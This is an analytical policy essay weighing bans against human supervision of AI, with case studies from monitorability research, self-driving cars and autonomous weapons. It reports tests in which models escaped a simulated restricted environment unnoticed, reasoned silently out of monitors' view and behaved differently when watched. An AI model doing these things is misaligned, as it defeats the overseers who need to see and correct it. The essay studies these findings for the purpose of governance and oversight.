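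A halt might not have saved Knight, though, because a limit only works if it measures what is going wrong. The router was buying some shares and selling others, so its effects on an index could largely have cancelled out.

Many AI systems do something that is easy to measure and limit. A company could cut off a purchasing agent that spends more than €5,000 in an hour, or stop the hiring tool once it has drafted 50 rejections that no recruiter has opened. These limits will sometimes interrupt good work, and they suit only systems that can stop safely. But they don't depend on anyone reacting within seconds or understanding why the system behaves as it does.

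### When the supervisor cannot judge the work

A supervisor's understanding matters much more when the danger is that the AI's work may be flawed. A recruiter who doubts an AI's score for a candidate can read the CV, but a hospital manager who asks an AI to redesign the hospital's network security may be unable to tell a sound design from one with a subtle flaw, and another week to review it would not help much.

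Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. They want a weaker, trusted judge, such as a person or a small model, to check the work of a stronger model that people don't yet trust. Recchia and colleagues found that simple forms of help gave human judges no overall advantage. They also point out that people most want AI's help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to know whether the AI is reliable.

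A stronger model can also be more persuasive when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and others in which an AI "consultant" had to argue for the correct answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the rest. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges' accuracy fell as the consultants improved.

Asking a model more questions doesn't always help. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found that people who went beyond one exchange with the model on factual questions were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This may partly be because people asked more about the questions they found hardest. Even so, the result gives little support to the hope that a determined layperson can expose a model's mistakes by questioning it.

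### Reading a model's reasoning

Supervisors can partly get around this problem by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that many models write in ordinary language before they answer. The hospital manager's security adviser might miss the hole in the finished design but could notice a line in which the model decided to skip a test. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new opportunity for safety, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile.

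*Monitorability* is the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (AISI's *Technical primer* (2026)). AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests leading models before release.

Early evidence was encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable", and that monitoring their reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only their actions and final answers. In March 2026, the company found that models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this reassuring (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*).

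By the autumn, safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which measured how well models could solve problems without writing anything down and how well they could control the content of their written reasoning when asked to.

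Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning silently. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved silent reasoning. Later training that rewards successful answers, and training on text written by other models, could increase models' control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call these two measures, silent reasoning and control over writing, imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. This result is more believable because it is uncomfortable for a company that relies on such monitoring. Developers can't prevent the loss of visibility just by avoiding careless mistakes, because it comes partly from the methods they use to make models better.

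AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

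AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, one recent model escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in another 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the recent model with its safeguards switched off.

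These tests show what models can do when told to, not how often they do it in ordinary use. But AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. If a model does this, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A legislature that agreed could protect human control with a fixed limit, for instance by forbidding developers to release models that score below a set level of monitorability. It would first need a better measure of monitorability than the ones Wang and colleagues consider imperfect.

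### From lost control to prohibition

The campaign group ControlAI goes further and wants governments to prohibit *superintelligence*, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. On its website, *Superintelligent AI*, it argues that no method exists to contain or control such a system, that one could arrive before 2030, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign.

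If supervisors cannot control such a system, requiring a firm to supervise it achieves nothing. If the harm is irreversible, nobody can correct the rules afterwards. If a single developer can cause it, restraint by most developers is not enough. The first step is the weakest, because no method of control exists today but someone may still find one. The argument therefore supports a prohibition that lasts until such methods exist better than it supports a permanent one.

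On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil-society organisations asked for something closer to that. They called on governments to limit *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, "until it can be done safely" (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). Two of the organisations behind the statement, CeSIA and The Future Society, also help lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Part of the group's reasoning is that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap.

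The signatories object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn these limits into a common threshold with independent verification. They also want an authority that can require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down. Most of these proposals involve supervision by regulators, built around one fixed limit.

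More than 60 organisations and experts have gone further and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre). On 28 September 2026, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute asked for immediate limits on self-improvement. That November, the institute published a condemnation of Anthropic for racing towards self-improvement (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)).

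Governments have so far preferred ongoing control. In September, more than twenty leaders, from countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, declared in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked countries to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. As with a trading halt, crossing a fixed limit would prompt people to meet and decide, but the leaders did not say that development would stop while they talked. Neither the United States nor China had signed at publication. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their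 risks.

### Can anyone define and verify the ban?

Developers have to know in advance what a ban covers. ControlAI's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply until somebody had built the system, because a model's power over companies and nations depends on what people let it do as well as on what it can do. A legal ban would instead need a criterion that inspectors could test earlier, such as a performance level or an amount of computing power.

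Self-improvement is hard to define for a different reason: it has no obvious starting point. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. He notes that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software. People still directed that work, so a ban with a narrow definition might not cover it, while one with a broad definition might prohibit most programming at AI companies.

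Measuring the effect of AI's help instead of the amount also has problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in a report for Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose a law allowed AI to add no more than half a year of extra progress per year. Anthropic would be breaking the law by METR's estimate, which implies that AI added 0.8 of a year. If the true share were 40%, AI would have added only 0.4 of a year, and Anthropic would be complying. Outsiders can't easily check which is right, because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors.

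Verification can therefore require the same insight into AI that supervisors lack. A physical or digital barrier around a model does not remove the need for that insight. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) points out that developers moved quickly to lock their systems down after the escapes of summer 2026, but that people can't contain what they can't see. Inspectors who test whether a model is below a capability threshold would also have to consider that it might behave differently when observed.

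This is a strong objection to a ban on superintelligence as the campaign words it, and to any limit on self-improvement that depends on estimates like METR's. It is weaker against a ban on something inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the electricity it uses, because they can check these without understanding the model. Such a limit would miss small, efficient models, as compute thresholds already do. But inspectors would be monitoring people and buildings, while anyone supervising a finished superintelligence would have to monitor something more capable than they are. Prohibition has the advantage if inspectors can find the people building a superintelligence more reliably than supervisors can control it once it is built.

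### Using AI to supervise AI

Another reply is that people can supervise AI with automated help. AISI writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one leading AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning. The automated check on Anthropic's coding agent, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands, doesn't tire and can keep up with the agent, so this reply largely answers the concern about speed.

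A second automated check that also caught 89% of the commands, independently of the first, would raise the total caught to 1 − 0.11², or about 98.8%. But two models trained in similar ways would probably miss some of the same commands, and if the second missed exactly the same ones as the first, it would add nothing. People can only find out how much the monitors overlap by testing them on known mistakes.

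The reply is less well supported on capability. One proposed method, called *debate*, has two copies of a strong model argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Recchia and colleagues explain that it works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive than false ones, which human bias makes uncertain. Their own disappointing results came from an old model and very simple methods, so better methods might still work.

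Developers may also be able to keep models easier to supervise. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had previously become less useful to monitors. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power for each answer.

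These results undermine the claim that people will inevitably lose track of what AI is doing. However, they concern today's models, and ControlAI's argument is about far more capable systems. A developer under competitive pressure also has a reason to choose a cheaper model that is harder to read, unless the law or its customers discourage that choice.

### What stopping would cost

The leaders who signed the September call also wrote that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. A general moratorium would delay those benefits, and some people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. It would also make the danger worse if careful developers stopped and a reckless one gained an advantage by continuing in secret.

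How much this matters depends on what the ban covers and how long it lasts. A limit on self-improvement would leave hospitals, schools and programmers free to use the models they already have. As an invented example, suppose advanced AI would bring 100 equally good years of benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year pause loses about 1% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. A 30-year pause would have to lower it by more than 30 points. Nobody can measure these chances well, and a pause that only good developers respected might raise the risk of catastrophe.

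The drawbacks of stopping are therefore a good argument against a long, general moratorium, but a much weaker one against a short, narrow limit that the main developers all obey. Even some people at AI companies want a slower pace. In September 2026, heads of major AI firms asked the UN to regulate the technology (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and discussed how to pace AI self-improvement.

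A limit that applies "until it can be done safely" also needs an authority to decide when that is. The authority would have to judge developers' evidence about systems that are becoming harder to monitor. If that trend continues, developers may never be able to make a convincing case, and a pause meant to be short could last for decades. That risk would at least give them a strong commercial reason to build models whose reasoning people can follow.

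## What do self-driving cars and autonomous weapons show?

Carmakers and armed forces had to choose between fixed limits and human supervision long before most AI developers did. American roads now have both cars that a person must watch constantly and cars with no human driver, so investigators can see how each kind fails. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing how to keep weapons under human control, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

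### Two ways to automate a car

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on almost any road, but the driver must watch throughout and take over when the system makes a mistake. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars drive themselves only within an *operational design domain*, meaning the places, speeds and weather that engineers designed them to handle. California makes this a legal limit by requiring any company that wants to run a driverless service to disclose the domain to the state's motor vehicle department and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

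The limit on where and when a driverless car can operate replaces some of the driver's judgment. In a snowstorm, a Tesla driver has to judge whether the system can handle the conditions, whereas a driverless car has to detect that it is outside its limits and stop somewhere safe. Engineers can also test a car much more thoroughly on one city's streets than on every road in the country.

People still supervise driverless cars, but from further away. Waymo's cars can send remote staff requests for advice, for example about how to treat a broken traffic light. Waymo had enough staff for an ordinary day, but when a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood still in the road.

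Restricting self-driving cars to an approved area doesn't guarantee that they drive well there either. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. The district recorded further violations after Waymo changed its software. Cameras on the buses caught these violations, so the district didn't have to rely on Waymo to report them.

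A regulator also needs honest information from companies to enforce a limit. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it found the company had misrepresented safety information.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

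On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to correct it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was still roughly 109 metres away. An attentive driver needs about 55 metres to react and stop from that speed, although in the dark a person might have seen her later than the radar did.

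Uber's software failed to identify the pedestrian, classifying her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, because false alarms had made the car brake unnecessarily. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

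The safety driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber and the state. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Arizona supervised such tests lightly. Operator control, firm-level risk management and regulator supervision therefore all failed in this case. The legal consequences fell mainly on the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Green feared that caseworkers who sign off on an algorithm's decisions would take the blame in the same way.

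A simple automatic safeguard might have saved Herzberg. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but like Knight Capital's losses, it suggests that limits can help by acting before people can.

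Ordinary drivers make the same mistake as Uber's employee. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge when the hazard became visible, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. The figure doesn't measure how often drivers did step in, because NHTSA examined only crashes, but it shows that supervisors don't always react even when they have enough time.

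A fixed limit can make this kind of supervision easier without removing the driver. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using assistance systems outside the conditions they were designed for. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, runs only on roads the company has mapped, so the driver supervises fewer kinds of situations. A camera also detects when the driver stops looking ahead.

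### What the crash data can and cannot show

Waymo's own researchers have published the most careful comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with human crash rates on similar streets. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the plausible range was wide, from 39% to 99% fewer. Waymo's later public figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90%.

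Tesla reported in November 2025 that customers using its supervised system drove about 5 million miles for each major collision, compared with about 700,000 miles for American drivers in general. That is 86% fewer major collisions per mile, almost the same as Kusano and colleagues' result for Waymo.

The two percentages measure different things. Tesla's figure describes the system and its driver together, so a mile counts as safe even if the driver had to correct the system's mistake to prevent a crash. The figure can't show how safely the system would drive alone, or how much the driver contributes. Tesla also compared its customers with all American drivers, many of whom have older cars without automatic braking. Waymo's researchers adjusted for location and road type, which matters because motorways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

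Federal crash reports do not allow a fair comparison between driverless cars and cars that use driver assistance under human supervision. Since June 2025, a company that runs driverless cars has had to report crashes that cause more than $1,000 of property damage. For driver assistance, NHTSA mainly requires reports of serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. A raw count will therefore make driverless cars look worse. Carmakers also do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles their customers drive with assistance switched on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for supervised driving.

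Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an equally dangerous fleet would average about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, with a 22% chance of none.

Individual cases from 2026 are also hard to interpret. In January a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. But Waymo based that comparison on its own model, and federal investigators opened an inquiry.

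The better-controlled evidence suggests that driverless cars operating in a limited area are safer than human drivers on similar streets. No one has published a comparison with supervised systems on those streets, so the evidence does not show that driverless cars are safer than those systems. Independent evidence that supervised systems improve safety is scarce. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

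### Weapons that choose their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, has compared the two fields. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots already require predictability, operational constraints, and either human supervision or a fail-safe. Weapons are a harder case in at least one respect, because an enemy will try to fool their sensors and jam their radio links, a threat that self-driving cars don't normally face.

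An *autonomous weapon system* selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After someone launches it or switches it on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a *target profile*, such as the signal of an enemy radar. The ICRC's (2021) test is whether a person chose the specific target. A drone that circles until it finds a tank is therefore autonomous, while one that flies itself to a tank its pilot chose is not.

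Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years, for instance to shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, which leaves the crew little time to decide on each shot. They must decide beforehand what the weapons may shoot at and when to turn them on. In 2021 the ICRC found that militaries mostly limited autonomous weapons to military objects and short periods of use, and kept civilians away. An operator also supervised almost all of these weapons in real time and could override or deactivate them.

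Even this combination can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their operators to trust the software. The operators could have stopped a launch, but they had only seconds to decide and little reason to think the screen was wrong.

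### The Red Cross proposal

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC asks governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The full position, which the ICRC (2026) published in March, adds requirements for supervision.

| Proposed rule | Illustration | Effect on human control |
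|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand and predict | A drone that changes its own targeting criteria in flight | Replaces supervision, because the operator could not know what to look out for |
| Ban weapons that target people | A border gun that fires at anyone who approaches | Replaces supervision; no operator may authorise it |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | A tank or warship, but not a bus carrying soldiers | Leaves fewer difficult judgements |
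| Limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes | One valley for half an hour | Keeps the commander's information current |
| Use only where civilians are absent | A stretch of open sea | Makes a mistake less harmful |
| Require supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | An operator who can call off an attack | Is itself operator control |

The type of target affects how likely an autonomous weapon is to hit something it should not. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same to a sensor in both cases. Tanks do not switch to civilian use in this way, so a weapon restricted to tanks is much less likely to make this mistake.

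Limits on area and duration, by contrast, help a commander predict what a weapon will encounter. A commander who has just checked five square kilometres for civilians can predict fairly well what a weapon will find there in the next half hour, but nobody can do that for 500 square kilometres over a whole night. In its 2021 position, the ICRC explicitly says these limits should "enable human judgement and control" over a specific attack. Super Cruise's map similarly leaves the driver with a job that a person can do.

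Fixed limits also still apply when supervision breaks down. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot. Once the link is gone, a rule that requires an operator to be able to intervene can't protect anyone, but a timer or boundary programmed into the drone still can. So can a self-destruct mechanism, which the ICRC would require where necessary.

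The proposed ban on targeting people is the most contested part. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight has legal protection, but may look much like one who is still fighting to a sensor. Police forces and criminals might also acquire such weapons.

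Supporters of autonomy reply that machines could be more precise than frightened soldiers. The ICRC objects that the proper comparison is between a person who chooses a weapon's target and one who uses a weapon without choosing its target, and that the second knows less about what will happen. This argument is persuasive when a soldier has time to look, but less so when the alternative to an autonomous weapon is shelling the area, and the ICRC has no data comparing civilian deaths under the two methods.

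Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with the ban. Many remotely controlled weapons can already find and track targets, and the ICRC acknowledges that a software update, or just a change of military doctrine, could let them fire by themselves. An inspector who examined one of these weapons might find no evidence of a violation.

### What "meaningful human control" requires

Many supporters of a treaty sum up its aim as "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but its content comes mostly from the laws of war. According to an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, an expert group of governments confirmed in 2023 that control is needed to uphold three principles. *Distinction* means attacking only military targets. *Proportionality* forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the practical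 steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. A person has to make these judgements about a particular attack, so they must at least be able to foresee what will trigger the weapon, where and when it may strike, and what else is nearby.

The group's draft report of July 2026 turned this into duties. It required human judgement and control, with specific measures to put them into practice. It also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable and tested in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC called the draft a strong basis for negotiations but criticised it for not banning weapons that target people and for dropping an earlier restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

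In September, on the last day of the experts' talks, American and Russian diplomats pushed through heavy cuts to the duties of control, The Washington Post reported. They removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that people review AI-selected targets before a strike, according to accounts of the Post's article by Xinhua, China's state news agency, and in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

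Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the final text sufficient to start negotiations. But a rule that requires human control without requiring predictability lets an operator approve a target without knowing how the weapon will behave. That operator resembles the recruiter who approves a score without reading the CV, and may be just as prone to automation bias.

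The United States had accepted similar duties at home in a 2023 Pentagon directive, which contains several provisions like the ones its diplomats deleted, including reliance on human judgement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but by late September his administration had not published one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

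### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to negotiating one.

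The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology, and also raised procedural objections. Russia's legal argument has some force against part of the proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because the ICRC accepts that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can predict or limit. A treaty would mainly make that ban explicit. The argument is much weaker against the proposed ban on targeting people, which the ICRC describes as an addition to existing law.

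The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an "instrument", and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but JURIST's account of the outcome matches his. The deletion matters because prohibitions and restrictions are the two parts of the Red Cross proposal. The experts may still include both, but the wording does not oblige them to.

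Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Løvold concludes that serious supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. They could then write stronger rules without Russia's consent, but those rules would bind Russia and the United States only if those countries joined.

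The ICRC cites as a precedent the ban on blinding laser weapons, which CCW members adopted before the weapons were widely used. Acting early probably helped because few armies depended on such lasers. But autonomous weapons are already in use, and military planners see large advantages in them. The ICRC also cites the landmine treaty as a success, but the United States and Russia never joined it, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave. Like New Orleans with its ban on facial recognition, those governments gave up an early commitment when keeping it began to look dangerous.

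### Keeping nuclear decisions with people

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on a narrower point. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like California's rule on dismissals, the principle requires a human decision in every case. Neither country gives up much by accepting it, since neither leader wants to hand that decision to a machine.

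The principle keeps AI from making the decision but still allows AI to shape it. A president might have only minutes to judge a warning that an AI system produced, with no independent way to check it. The president would formally make the decision, but the AI system's warning would have largely framed it.

In unofficial dialogues meant to inform both governments, American and Chinese security experts proposed in September 2026 to build on the principle. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents a view from each country. The experts want explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command and communication systems, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, also proposed protecting energy,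 finance and healthcare systems, and setting up a hotline for AI incidents.

The limit on attacking command systems addresses a danger that supervision handles badly. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Keeping such software away from nuclear command networks prevents some of these mistakes. The hotline gives people a way to sort out the incidents that still occur, much as a trading halt does.

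Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the term for very different amounts of autonomy. Agreement will not be quick, since Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

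Where governments don't set limits, a supplier can try to write them into a contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes.

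Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, according to DW. On weapons, Anthropic argued that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough", and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The limit on surveillance is therefore a full red line, while the limit on weapons could in principle end once someone showed that the technology was reliable enough. The contract dispute was partly about who should judge that evidence.

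The department said that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of removing people from targeting decisions. If so, the assurances would have restricted it little in practice, but they would have given a company a say over military operations. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) notes that the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". Anthropic also complained that the department's proposed compromise came with legal wording that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will, which would have left them very weak as limits.

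After the talks failed, the department used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that the judge called the government's conduct retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

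The dispute shows that a contractual limit can do little to restrain a customer with the power of a state. California can keep a robotaxi off its roads, but Anthropic could only refuse to sell on the department's terms. The department had also commissioned models from OpenAI, Google and the maker of the Grok chatbot, so Anthropic's refusal did not settle whether the military would use AI in autonomous weapons.

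## When is each approach preferable, and how can they be combined?

Banning an activity forfeits its benefits, while supervising it keeps most of them but lets some harm through. Lawmakers can estimate, at least roughly, which loss is larger. They can also often avoid choosing between the two approaches by setting a fixed limit on one part of a problem and having people supervise the rest.

### Eight conditions

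| Condition | Favours a fixed limit | Favours ongoing human control |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | One failure could do lasting damage | People can undo most failures |
| Definition of the harm | Lawmakers can describe the harmful act in advance | Only someone who knows the case can recognise it |
| Catch rate | Supervisors miss most harms | Supervisors stop most harms |
| Evasion rate | The banned activity mostly stops | Much of it continues out of sight |
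| Speed | The damage is done before anyone can react | There is time to look and think |
| Value of the use | Society would lose little without it | Society would lose a lot without it |
| Pace of change | The dangerous act stays the same for years | New versions keep appearing |
| Capacity of the regulator | Inspectors can check a simple fact but not a safety plan | Experts can judge a firm's work |

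These conditions often conflict. A coding agent works too fast for people to approve each step carefully, which favours fixed limits, but it is also useful and changes every few months, which favours supervision.

### When a ban is worth its cost

The figures here are an illustration, and all of them are invented except the two catch rates. Suppose that each action an AI system takes is worth $10, that supervising it costs $1, and that one action in 1,000 is harmful. A supervisor with a catch rate of *k* stops that share of the harmful actions. If each one that gets through does *H* dollars of damage, a supervised action is worth on average:

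$10 − $1 − (1 − *k*) × *H* ÷ 1,000

A ban that everybody obeys is worth $0, because it prevents both the benefit and the damage. The ban is therefore better when the supervised action is worth less than nothing, which happens when:

*H* > $9,000 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The paid testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and the automated check caught 89%. With supervisors like the testers, a ban is better once the harm exceeds $9,000 ÷ 0.864, or about $10,400. With the automated check, a ban is better only once the harm exceeds $9,000 ÷ 0.11, or about $81,800.

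The quality of supervision matters much more than its price. Even if supervision were free, these figures would rise only to about $11,600 and $90,900.

Lawmakers can also leave the system alone, in which case an action is worth $10 − *H* ÷ 1,000. Supervision is better than this only if it prevents more than a dollar of damage per action. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the harm must exceed about $7,400, so supervision by the testers is the best choice only for harms between $7,400 and $10,400. Leaving the system alone is better below that range, and a ban is better above it. The automated check is the best choice over a much wider range, from about $1,100 to $81,800.

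### How evasion changes the result

Some people will ignore any ban. Let *e* be the evasion rate, and assume that nobody supervises the activity that continues. For every action that would have happened without a law, the ban then lets through *e* × *H* ÷ 1,000 of damage on average, and supervision lets through (1 − *k*) × *H* ÷ 1,000. Since *H* ÷ 1,000 appears in both, the ban prevents more harm only if:

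*e* < 1 − *k*

A ban prevents more harm than supervision only if the evasion rate is lower than the share of harms that supervision misses. A ban would prevent more harm than the testers even if 86% of the activity continued, but it would have to keep evasion below 11% to prevent more than the automated check.

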